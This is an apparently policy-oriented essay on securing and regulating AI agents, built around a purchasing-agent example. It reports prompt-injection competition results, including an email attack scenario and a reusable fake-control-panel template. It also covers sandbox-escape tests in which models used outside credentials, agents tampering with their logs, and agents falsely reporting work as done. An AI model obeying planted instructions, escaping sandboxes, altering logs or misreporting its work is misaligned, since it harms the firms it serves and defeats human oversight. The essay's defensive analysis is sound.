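Outsiders can often write text that an agent will read. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it works on as one body of text, and it has no reliable way to tell which parts to obey. Attackers can exploit this weakness by planting instructions in the material, a technique called prompt injection. A supplier might add a line in white letters at the foot of a quote, telling purchasing systems to include the lowest competing offer in their reply.

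*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that measured how often such attacks work. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and let the attacker write part of the material the agent would read. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker writes a marketing email meant to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it.

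The participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Each successful attempt cost less than $5 in prize money. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that call tools, which are the closest to the purchasing agent, compared with 3.13% against agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard and 2.51% against coding agents. The correlation between capability and safety was weak and not statistically significant, so more capable models were not reliably safer.

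These rates may overstate the risk to a real purchasing agent. The attackers could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger, and the organisers had asked vendors to turn off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound, but only for attacks that get a single turn, and a supplier who negotiates by email gets many. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. When the organisers replayed a set of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

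The rates may also be too low, because they leave out harmful actions that the agent revealed in its reply. Counting those, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. A firm where nobody reads the agent's reports would be exposed to all of these actions. The rates also include failed attempts by people who were still experimenting, whereas a serious attacker would start with a text that already works. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against other models 44% to 81% of the time. One template, which shows the agent a fake control panel for a simulated world, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

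### How small rates add up

If each attack has a probability *p* of succeeding and the agent reads *n* of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding at each exposure, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent exposures is about 87%. A firm that receives 10,000 supplier messages a year would reach 200 exposures if one message in fifty contained an attack.

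| Chance per exposure | 20 exposures | 200 exposures | 2,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | Over 99% |

Making a model ten times better at resisting attacks gives the firm using it little lasting protection if attackers respond by sending ten times as many, which takes them almost no extra effort.

The formula overstates the danger when attacks resemble each other. Two hundred copies of one text sent to one model will probably succeed or fail together. But successes in the competition rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, which suggests that attackers don't run out of ideas quickly.

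Deployers control what a successful attack on an agent can achieve, because they choose which tools, data and credentials the agent can use. Regulators can do little about how many attacks outsiders send, and only providers can make models more resistant.

### Listing tools and trimming access

A firm can't limit access that it doesn't know about, so it needs an inventory of the agent's tools. The finance agent that Nannini and colleagues describe, which checks invoices and triggers payments, uses at least five kinds of outside system, including banking software, email and document storage. The inventory should record what the agent can read, change and send through each tool, and which credentials it uses. For the purchasing agent, part of it might look like this:

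| Tool | Gives access to private data | Brings in outsiders' text | Can send or change things outside | Narrower access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Read the quotes folder, no sending |
| Web search | No | Yes | Yes, through the search terms | Listed supplier sites only |
| Budgets and past prices | Yes | No | No | Read-only, for the product it is buying |
| Ordering system | Yes | No | Yes | Orders to approved suppliers, no changes to bank details |

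An inventory based on what staff remember will be incomplete. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three of its four incidents. The fourth was in a further set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. If a leading AI company can lose track of which agents are online, an ordinary firm can too. Firms should build their inventories from login records and network traffic, then compare them with what the designers intended.

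A tool that runs any code the agent writes can reach every file and connection available to the computer it runs on. An inspector learns almost nothing from an entry that reads only "code runner", so the entry should also list what the code can reach. Nannini and colleagues note that the draft European cybersecurity standard flags open-ended code execution as a risk.

Once the firm has an inventory, it can apply least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the access its present task needs. Computer scientists set out this principle in the 1970s, but it is harder to apply to agents because they choose their own steps, whereas a programmer can work out from ordinary software's code which files it will open. It is better to start with too little access, record each request that the software refuses, and widen access only where a person finds the request reasonable. This will be annoying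 for the first few weeks, and firms are tempted to grant broad access instead in case the agent needs it.

Time limits reduce the damage from stolen credentials. If a password that the firm changes once a year leaks at a random moment, a thief can use it for six months on average. A login token that lasts 15 minutes gives the thief seven or eight minutes on average. Keeping the credential hidden from the model is better still, because a planted instruction then can't make the agent reveal it. The agent can write a tool call that names the order, and separate software can add the login before passing the call on.

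Neither measure prevents misuse during the task. An agent deceived by a forged quote can place the order with a token issued a minute earlier, so the firm still has to limit what the token allows.

### Private data, untrusted content and outward action

Limits on individual tools don't prevent dangerous combinations of them. A widely used rule is that no agent should be able to read private data, take in untrusted content and send information out at the same time. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An attacker who wants to steal a firm's secrets through its agent needs the agent to read content containing the attacker's instructions, have access to the secrets and be able to send them out. Removing any one of these abilities blocks the theft, however easily the model can be tricked.

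The purchasing agent in its original form breaks the rule. Its mailbox alone has all three properties, since it contains confidential messages, receives quotes from strangers and can send replies. The firm could comply by dividing the work among three agents:

- A research agent browses supplier sites and sends suppliers questions, without seeing the firm's budgets or past prices.
- A comparison agent reads quotes alongside budgets and past prices, but can't send email, browse the web or place orders.
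- An ordering agent sees the firm's data and places orders, but never reads text that a supplier wrote.

This division separates reading from acting, and it depends on what passes between the agents. If the comparison agent sends the ordering agent a written recommendation, a planted instruction can travel with it, and the three agents together are as exposed as one. The comparison agent should instead fill in a form with a supplier number from the approved list, a product code, a quantity and a price. Ordinary software can check each field. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs of this general kind, which keep untrusted material from deciding what an agent does next. (An agent's saved notes need the same treatment, or text that it read on Monday can reach the ordering agent on Friday.)

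The system could still order the forty desk chairs without a person, as long as an approved supplier's offer fit the form. But it couldn't haggle alone, because that means answering a supplier's email while knowing the budget and the competing offers. It also couldn't settle a dispute over a late invoice alone, which requires reading the supplier's complaint, looking up payment records and replying. And it couldn't buy from a company it had just found on the web until someone added that company to the approved list. If a buyer has to answer 30 such messages a week and each takes five minutes, the rule adds two and a half hours of work a week. That seems acceptable for most firms, though not for one that bought the agent mainly to negotiate.

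The rule also has gaps. What counts as untrusted is hard to define, since an employee's email may contain a forwarded message from a supplier. The rule protects secrets but does little to prevent financial loss. An agent could follow a planted instruction to buy 1,200 chairs without access to any private data, and misleading text could still lead the comparison agent to rank a dishonest supplier first. A drafter should therefore extend the last element, sending information out, to cover any change outside the agent's own workspace, and should keep the spending caps.

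### Sandboxes and the November 2026 tests

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The purchasing agent could open suppliers' attachments in one, since they may contain malicious code. But sandboxes have flaws, so it matters how an agent acts when it finds one. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models got out of their sandbox in July through a previously unknown vulnerability.

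In an evaluation published in November 2026, Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in deliberately weakened sandboxes and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The result for Mythos 5.2 matters to ordinary firms because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the generally available Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

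*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes another evaluation, which distinguishes reaching outside a sandbox from misusing what is there. Misuse means using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. The evaluation gives a model a routine task in one of 26 weakened sandboxes and places something helpful, such as a password, just outside. The instructions never permit the model to leave. The newest models still reached outside in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios, but they misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8%.

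Instructions made a large difference in these tests. Faisal reports that naming the type of sandbox and listing six plain rules made models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. Giving them a tool for reporting weaknesses cut the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points, presumably because they had an alternative to exploiting the gap or giving up. Some ordinary instructions raised the rate. When Anthropic removed text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly, the rate fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed it by at most six points. Deployers may therefore create much of the risk themselves when they tell an agent to "do whatever it takes".

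The improvement between models is real, but it is a poor basis for a rule. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Anthropic has not fully established why its newer models do better, so it can't promise that the next model will behave as well. A firm that relied on good behaviour would have faced a risk about 13 times higher with Mythos 5 than with Mythos 5.2, while working permissions would have blocked missteps by either model. Even at a misstep rate of 3.1%, a firm whose agents met 22 independent temptations like those in the tests would have about an even chance of at least one misstep.

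Real offices presumably offer fewer temptations than a test designed to include them, and the tested models ran without the safeguards in released products. Anthropic warns that the test's rates are not real-world probabilities and that better instructions don't replace a properly configured and patched sandbox. However, a model may behave better if it suspects it is being tested.

An agent's good behaviour is most useful as a second layer of protection, behind a sandbox. If a firm's sandbox has a usable gap in 1% of tasks, an agent that exploits 39% of gaps would escape in about one task in 256, and one that exploits 3.1% would escape in about one in 3,200. Without the sandbox, safety in every task would depend on the model's behaviour alone.

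### Third-party tools and connectors

Firms rarely build all of an agent's tools themselves. They install connectors, often written and run by other companies, that link the agent to outside services such as accounting programs. A connector may hold the firm's login, receive its data and return text that the agent reads. A dishonest developer could also plant an instruction in the connector's description, which the model reads to decide when to use the tool.

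Anthropic's four incidents show how a supplier's mistake can become the firm's problem, since all of them occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, so vetting the partner would have removed only part of the problem. Anthropic says it has since developed practices for outside evaluators.

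Before connecting a tool, the firm should find out who runs it, where its data goes and what access it needs. It should reject a currency converter that requests access to a whole mailbox, for example. The firm should give each tool its own credential, so that it can cut off one without disabling the rest, and treat everything the tool returns as untrusted content.

A single check goes out of date when the connector changes. A developer could offer a harmless connector for six months, sell the business, and leave the new owner to add a line that copies every order to an outside address. Firms should install a fixed version and review updates before accepting them. Review may delay the repair of a security flaw that attackers already know about, so a short deadline for reviewing security updates, say two days, is a reasonable compromise. When the connector runs on its developer's own servers,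 the firm can't choose which version it uses, so it has to limit the connector's access and rely on a contract that requires notice of changes.

### Mandating techniques or tested results

A regulator could require named techniques, such as sandboxes and credentials that expire within an hour. Inspectors can check for these quickly, and small firms know what to do. But the list may become outdated. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which newer attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. Their own competition included SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. It was one of the open-weight models, which they describe as generally less robust, though it might have done worse without that training. A law that named the technique would have given false assurance to people who relied on it.

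Official standards can be out of date before they are published. Nannini and colleagues point out that a detailed survey of attacks on agents and a widely used list of the ten main threats came out after the drafting cycle for the EU's cybersecurity standard, and the working documents did not yet reflect either.

The alternative is to require a result, for example that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds, and let firms choose how to achieve it. This rewards better defences as they appear. But tests also go out of date, because a fixed set of attacks soon becomes easy to pass. The result also depends on who does the attacking. In the competition, four individuals contributed all the attacks in the four most widely applicable groups, so a test without people of that skill could have missed them. By the 3/*n* rule, a provider also needs about 3,000 attempts without a success to show with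 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, and this holds only for attacks like the ones it tried.

The choice is less stark than it looks, because access principles age much more slowly than defensive techniques. Least privilege has survived fifty years of changes in computing. A law can reasonably require that software outside the model enforces narrow permissions, without naming a product or method, and leave specific techniques to guidance that the regulator updates every year. It can then use tests to find out whether the permissions work. A duty might read:

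> A deployer must keep an inventory of every tool, connector and credential available to each covered agent. The inventory must state what the agent can read, change and send through each one, and the deployer must check it against access records every [month]. Software outside the model must limit each agent to the access its current task needs. Credentials must expire when the task ends or within [one hour], whichever comes first. No agent or group of agents working on a task may combine access to confidential data, access to content from outsiders, and the ability to send information or make changes outside the deployer's systems, unless a person approves each outward action or software restricts the action to preset fields and recipients. At least every [six] months, and after any major change to the model or tools, the provider must have independent testers attack the agent with current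 methods. The testers must report how often their attacks succeeded and the most harm they could cause.

The report on harm is more useful than the success rate. If testers deceive the ordering agent in 5% of attempts but can only make it buy the wrong approved chair for under $200, the firm can accept that. But a rate of 0.1% would be unacceptable for an agent that can change suppliers' bank details. Regulators could also waive the testing for agents that lack one of the three properties and can spend very little. This would give firms a reason to remove access their agents don't need instead of paying testers to attack them.

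## Keeping records and dividing responsibility

Tight permissions make harmful orders rarer and less damaging, but some will still go through. Someone then has to work out what happened and which of several companies should have prevented it.

### One order and five parties

Suppose, as before, that the employee's email asking for forty desk chairs says the fabric must meet the building's fire rules, but the agent buys chairs with no fire rating. The firm can't use them, and the supplier won't take them back because staff have already assembled them. The table shows what each party knew before the order went out.

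| Party | What it knew | What it didn't know | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | In tests, the model often treated missing information as harmless | That anyone used the model to buy furniture | The model's training, and the warnings to customers |
| Scaffold builder | Its software shortens long emails to save money | That it had turned "must meet the fire rules" into "fire-rated if possible" | How the software shortens emails |
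| Deployer (the firm) | Chairs need a fire rating, and orders under $10,000 go out unreviewed | That the software shortens emails | The approval threshold |
| Tool operator (an online furniture catalogue) | An update had left some fire ratings blank | That agents relied on the ratings | The update, and the notice to customers |
| User (the employee) | What she had asked for | That the chosen chairs had no rating | The order, which she could have cancelled within a day |

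Any one of these changes might have prevented the purchase, but nobody knew all the facts. Reed and colleagues cite an argument that accountability makes sense only when the same party has the relevant knowledge and can control the risk. If the law made that a condition for any duty, nobody might be accountable for the chairs. But putting every duty on the firm would make it accountable for email-shortening software it had never heard of.

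A party that both knows about a risk and can control it should have the duty to address it. The scaffold builder knows that its software shortens emails and can change how it does so, so it should have to test whether the shortened versions keep the conditions in the originals. The catalogue's operator knows about its own update and can announce it, so it should have to do so. When one company has the knowledge and another has the control, the law should make the first inform the second. The model provider can't set the firm's approval threshold, but it can warn the firm that the model tends to ignore blanks. The firm could then send any order with a missing rating to a person.

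Reed and colleagues give three reasons why such warnings may never arrive: companies keep weaknesses confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, and some risks arise only when one company's technology interacts with another's. The blank rating, for example, did no damage until a model that ignores blanks read it. A contract only partly solves this, because a firm that doesn't know about a weakness can't ask for a clause about it.

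UK financial regulation already requires a firm that outsources a service to ensure that the supplier discloses developments that could materially affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues say this led suppliers to offer contract terms designed for financial firms, but they expect AI companies to resist similar terms for agents because agents' behaviour is so hard to predict. A large bank might get those terms anyway, but a bakery that uses an agent to reorder flour lacks that bargaining power, so it needs the law to impose these duties on the supplier.

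The firm that uses the agent should still be the first held responsible, as Reed and colleagues also conclude, because it chose to use the agent and outsiders can identify the firm.

### Article 25 and the switch from deployer to provider

The EU AI Act gives each company in the chain its own duties. A model's provider must document the model and give companies that build on it the information they need to comply. For a high-risk system, the system's provider has most of the duties, including risk management, technical documentation and automatic logging, and the deployer has those in Article 26. In the chair example, the scaffold builder would be the system's provider, but the high-risk duties don't apply to buying chairs.

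Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case matters most for agents, because a single instruction can change an agent's purpose. If a manager tells the purchasing agent to rank job applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a recruitment system, and the company that sold the agent is no longer the provider of that system.

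The firm would then have to assess software it didn't build. The final text of the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026) requires the original provider to help by supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. But Article 25 will apply only when the other high-risk duties start, from December 2027.

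The original provider owes no help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, sellers of general-purpose agents also need to exclude high-risk uses to stay out of the high-risk category, so most probably will. A firm that ignores the exclusion takes on a provider's duties without having a provider's documents, which may be fair to the firm but is unfair to job applicants if it uses the agent in hiring.

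### Hacker and Holweg's two proposals

In April 2026, before the amendment passed, Hacker and Holweg proposed two changes to these rules. One concerns regulated products such as medical devices. Under EU case law, general-purpose software counts as a medical device only if its manufacturer intends a medical use. A hospital that used an office agent to diagnose patients could therefore argue that the agent was not a medical device, and so not high-risk. Hacker and Holweg believe Article 25 already overrides this argument, but they want guidelines or, preferably, an amendment to confirm that the hospital's change of purpose is enough to make the agent high-risk.

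The proposal was also meant for machinery, but the Omnibus has since moved machinery to a group of products that Article 25 doesn't cover. The proposal would now help mainly with medical devices and similar products.

The proposal would close a gap, but it would make hospitals responsible for things they can't check, such as the data another company used to train the model. The other proposal addresses this by extending the duty to help so that it also covers the provider of the underlying model. Hacker and Holweg say that legislators removed model providers from that duty during the original negotiations.

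The Omnibus partly addresses this problem. The amended Article 25(4) requires a company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system to specify, in a written agreement with the system's provider, what information and access it will give. But the duty to help still falls only on the original system's provider. A hospital that has repurposed an office agent may have no contract with the model's provider and little chance of getting a good one. A legal right to the information, as Hacker and Holweg propose, would help the hospital more. Model providers would object to revealing trade secrets, so the right could at first cover test results and known failures.

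### What an action log should contain

Investigators can trace the chair order only if someone recorded it. Reed and colleagues quote the Mills Review, a 2026 report for the UK's financial regulator, which argues that customers and supervisors alike should be able to find out what the agent did, who authorised it and what came of it. For the chairs, a useful log would contain:

| Entry | For the chair order | Source |
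|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The employee's full email | Mail server |
| Authority | Her permission to spend up to $9,000 this month | Identity service |
| Tool call | "Order 40 of chair C-118 from supplier 27" | Software that carries out tool calls |
| Data used | The shortened email and the catalogue page, as the model received them | The same software |
| Result | The supplier's acceptance, price and delivery date | Supplier |
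| Approval | None, because the order was under $10,000 | Approval software |
| Version | The model, scaffold, settings and memory snapshot in use | Scaffold and model provider |

An investigator could compare the full email with the shortened one and find the scaffold builder's mistake in minutes. The saved catalogue page would show the blank rating, which the operator might have filled in on the live page by the time anyone looked. If a person had approved the order, the log should also include what the approval screen showed, so that nobody blames the reviewer for overlooking something it didn't show.

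When agents delegate, the log also has to include what they pass to each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording each agent's actions, handovers and intermediate outputs so that investigators can reconstruct the sequence of events that led to a failure.

Hacker and Holweg doubt that logging every step is practical, partly because of the storage and energy it would take. For the firm with 500 agents and 20,000 actions a day, storage is a minor problem. At 2 kilobytes per action, a basic log takes about 15 gigabytes a year. Saving everything the model read before each action, at perhaps 400 kilobytes a time, takes about 3 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Full records would be much more burdensome for a provider with millions of users, and they raise a serious privacy problem even for the smaller firm.

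### Why an agent can't keep its own log

Agents often report work as done when it wasn't, so their own reports aren't a reliable record of what they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required them to read a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs produced a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

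*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined false or unsupported claims in agents' reports and found that 235 (69.3%) overstated the agent's success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the main project and reported "Done", but the request depended on a contributor's separate copy. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, 679 cases (10.3%) involved a false account of what the agent had done. Both studies started from known failures, so they don't show how often agents misreport in general. The file-reading experiment does suggest that misreporting is common on long, tedious tasks.

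Software outside the agent should therefore write the log, and confirmation of a purchase should come from the supplier. An outside log still wouldn't reveal every failure. In the case of the agent that reported "Done", the log would have correctly recorded a successful upload. Someone has to compare the result with the instruction, so the log should include both.

The agent must also be unable to edit the log, since some of the agents in the July incident tried to interfere with theirs. A firm may be tempted to change an embarrassing entry too. A standard technique makes such changes detectable. For each entry, software computes a short code, called a hash, from that entry and the previous code:

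*h*ₙ = hash(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Changing one entry changes its code and every code after it. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the codes, so the software should send the latest one to an outsider, such as an auditor, every day. The auditor learns nothing about the log's contents, but the firm can no longer change entries from earlier days without being detected.

Hashes don't reveal an action that the firm never recorded. To find one, an inspector needs a second log from another company. If the supplier's log has thirty orders and the firm's has twenty-nine, the firm's log is missing an order. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that deployers and tool operators could both keep logs. The deployer's log would be more useful for understanding the agent's behaviour, and the tool operator's for understanding the tool's effects.

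### Retention and privacy

Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for six months, which may be too short to trace slow changes. If late deliveries in March lead an agent to avoid small suppliers, and no one notices until October, the firm may already have deleted the entries needed to explain the change. Chan and colleagues point out that some harms appear only after an agent has stopped running, and that investigators may have to combine its log with its replacement's log.

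Longer retention makes the privacy problem worse. The log contains employees' emails and reveals when they work and what they ask for. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over enough of people's activities, information about the agents may amount to information about the people. They suggest limiting how many records each party can see and in how much detail. A regulator looking for trends might get only totals, while an investigator with a compelling reason could see named records after an independent person approves the request.

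The firm can also keep different parts of the log for different periods:

> A deployer must record the instruction, authority, tool call, data used, result, approval and software versions for every action a covered agent takes outside its own workspace. Software that the agent cannot alter must create the record. The deployer must keep the text the agent read for [90] days and the rest for [two] years, or until an investigation ends if that is later. Each [day] it must give an independent party a code that would reveal later changes to the record. The provider must supply software that can do this.

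If the employee complained after 90 days, an investigator could no longer see the blank fire rating. That is a drawback, but it seems worse to keep a two-year record of everything that every agent reads.

### Agent identifiers

A supplier that receives a strange order from a firm's AI agent can't consult the firm's log and may not know which agent sent it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, like an aircraft's tail number. Unlike a signed grant, which shows what an agent is allowed to do, the identifier shows which instance acted. It could also link to information such as safety documents, past incidents, and the agents that started the instance or that it started.

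A website that receives a flood of faulty requests could use the agent's identifier to block it and notify the company running it. If the company found reports from other sites about the same identifier, it might shut the agent down. A login token for one website can't connect those reports. Someone dealing with an unfamiliar agent could also use the identifier to check whether an auditor had certified it.

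In the example most relevant to supply chains, a user starts an agent, which creates sub-agents through several companies and tells them to make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's identifier with the call, and police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could probably do this through internet addresses, so the identifiers would mainly save time. A scammer could also choose companies that don't issue identifiers, or run the agents privately.

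Identifiers also create risks. An attacker could alter one on its way to the supplier, invent one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections, digital signatures, and a cryptographic link between the identifier and each message would help against these attacks. But as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes, attackers could also steal identifiers. A firm could then be blamed for orders its agent never placed, so an identifier should never be the only evidence against anyone.

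Surveillance is harder to prevent because it uses the system as designed. Companies could compare identifiers to follow an agent from site to site, as they do with people through browser cookies, and governments could force the company running the agent to name its user. To limit this, an agent could show each supplier a different identifier, with only the deployer able to match them. But then suppliers couldn't discover by themselves that the same agent had misled several of them, which is one of the main benefits of identifiers. Losing that benefit is acceptable for an agent that buys chairs, but less so for one that telephones thousands of strangers.

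Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with identifiers. They think the case for them is strongest in large financial transactions and contact with people. They would still let agents without identifiers use services, perhaps with limits on the number of requests. That caution still seems justified, since the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale. A legislator could start by requiring identifiers for purchases above a set amount, a less ambitious step than the federal register in the AI AGENT Act.

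### Reporting incidents that involve several firms

In the first few days after the break-in at Hugging Face in July, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could have written a complete incident report. Hugging Face didn't know who had broken in, and OpenAI, which had the agents, didn't know what they had done.

The AI Act's main reporting duty for high-risk systems, in Article 73, depends partly on whether the provider has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and a serious incident. This works badly when several companies contribute to an incident. Suppose a similar duty covered purchasing agents, and nobody noticed the missing fire rating until a chair burned and injured someone. The model provider could honestly blame the catalogue, the catalogue's operator could blame the shortened email, and each could wait for another to report.

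The harm itself is a better trigger. The first company to learn of a serious incident would send the regulator a short report within, say, 72 hours, even if it didn't know the cause. The regulator would give the incident a number and use the log to identify the other companies involved. Each would have to preserve its records and, within two weeks, state what it had known and could have changed, as in the table of five parties. One authority should assemble the answers, because no company can see all the others' records.

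*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests assigning accountability to particular roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding a single decisive actor afterwards. Contracts between the firms involved could name who preserves the evidence and who answers the regulator. This matters mainly when agents from different companies interact. Nugteren notes in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that many products already coordinate several agents under one provider's control, and in those cases the provider can report alone.

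Small losses, such as one firm's $9,000 spent on useless chairs, shouldn't trigger this process, but they can reveal a wider fault. If the same software has weakened conditions in requests at 200 other firms, the scaffold builder should have to report the pattern. Deployers therefore need an easy way to tell the builder about failures that are too small to report to the regulator.

### Why a firm might prefer not to know

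All these records could be used against the firm that keeps them. Reed and colleagues warn that a firm that barely monitors its agents can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that monitors them closely loses that excuse and takes on a duty to intervene. Evidence gathered for one regulator can also be used by another. If a bank's monitoring for the financial regulator reveals bias in its lending, the same finding could show breaches of data protection law and the AI Act.

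Suppose good logs raise the chance that a fault comes to light from 10% to 80%. Ignoring what the firm saves by fixing faults early, it is better off without the logs unless the consequences are at most one-eighth as severe when it finds and reports the fault itself. The incentive to avoid keeping logs is weaker when the firm bears the loss, as with duplicate orders, because catching the fault saves it money. The incentive is strongest when the harm falls on outsiders, such as rejected job applicants, and those are the cases where regulators most need the records.

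The simplest remedy is to stop firms from benefiting from ignorance. If the law requires a log, the regulator can treat the firm as knowing whatever a proper log would have shown, and can assume that any missing entries would have counted against it. The firm should be able to challenge that assumption, because logs are also lost by accident. This remedy works poorly where the law doesn't specify what to record, since a firm could then comply with a log that leaves out anything damaging.

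Regulators can also reward firms for looking for their own failures and reporting them. The UK's data protection regulator already says in its enforcement policy that firms can expect it to take self-reporting into account. That promise is vague, and it doesn't bind other regulators. A stronger version would give a firm a fixed period to correct a fault it has reported, and prevent other regulators from using the report itself as evidence unless the firm had hidden the fault or failed to act. Those regulators could still investigate independently, and injured people could still claim compensation.

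Reed and colleagues would go further and have reviewers read logs and test results while the agent runs. They expect AI to do most of this work, and the Mills Review has recommended that the financial regulator develop such a system. It could detect a faulty model update at fifty banks before any single bank noticed the pattern. But a firm that knows the regulator is reading its log live has even more reason to record as little as possible, so a legislator should decide what the log must contain before giving anyone live access to it.

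## Checking compliance and choosing the legal form

A legislator who wants firms to prevent the thirty duplicate chair orders still has to choose what kind of rule to write. That choice determines what an inspector can check and whether anyone can check it before the chairs are delivered.

| Form | Possible rule on duplicate orders | What an inspector can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
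| Fixed technical limit | Software must block a fourth identical order within 24 hours | Whether the fourth order fails | The number will be wrong for some firms |
| Process duty | The firm must assess the risk of repeated orders and document its safeguards | Whether the assessment exists and makes sense | A firm can do the paperwork and stay just as exposed |
| Required outcome | No more than one order in 10,000 may be a duplicate | The firm's order records | Failures come to light only after they happen |
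| Liability after harm | The firm pays for whatever its agent orders | Nothing until someone makes a claim | It does little for people who can't prove what happened |
| Voluntary guidance | Firms should limit repeated orders | Nothing | Firms may ignore it |

### Outcomes, care and process in existing law

Reed and colleagues compare how data protection, platform, financial and AI law deal with systems that act by themselves. (Microsoft, which sells agents, funded the research.) Data protection law and UK financial regulation require firms to achieve particular outcomes, so in theory it doesn't matter why a firm failed, and it can't excuse itself by saying the AI acted alone. The Dutch tax authority tried that excuse after its scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, arguing that no person had decided to discriminate. The Dutch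 data protection authority rejected the argument because an organisation that uses such a system and acts on its output is responsible for the result.

Outcome rules are less strict in practice than they appear. Regulators publish guidance, and their enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed the guidance will only have to fix the problem. Reed and colleagues call the resulting standard "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but some way short of an absolute duty.

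The EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act require platforms to identify and reduce the risks from content that users post. These duties adapt to each firm, but firms may not know how much care is enough. The UK regulator Ofcom found that many platforms' first risk assessments left out important information and didn't clearly identify who was responsible for them. Both laws were also written for content that users provide. When Ofcom investigated illegal AI-generated images on X, it could examine how the platform handled them but not how the standalone Grok service created them. A rule written for today's agents could develop a similar gap as agents change.

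The EU AI Act mostly prescribes processes. Checking that a firm carried out a test requires no difficult judgement from the regulator, so enforcement is relatively cheap. But these processes make people safer only if legislators correctly predicted which ones matter. Reed and colleagues consider the Act both too broad and too narrow. A requirement that works for credit scoring may not suit content moderation, and the Act does not cover risks that nobody anticipated in 2024.

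### Reed and colleagues' proposals

Reed and colleagues discuss solutions that concern suppliers, including contract terms like those in financial outsourcing and the UK's regime for "critical third parties". Under this regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. A designated AI company would have to submit yearly self-assessments, test its services against set scenarios and rehearse its response to incidents. This would suit a model that fifty banks rely on, but it wouldn't help with the purchasing agent, because furniture orders don't threaten financial stability.

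For duties such as "reasonable care", they suggest that an AI system should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already applies a version of this standard by requiring self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A court could ask experienced buyers whether a competent colleague would have ordered the chairs.

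That standard is easy to understand, but comparing single decisions misses some of the risks of agents. A human buyer who gets one order in 200 wrong makes ten mistakes in 2,000 orders, spread over a year. An agent with the same error rate could make all ten in one night, or make the same mistake at every firm that uses it. The comparison should therefore also cover the total harm over a period.

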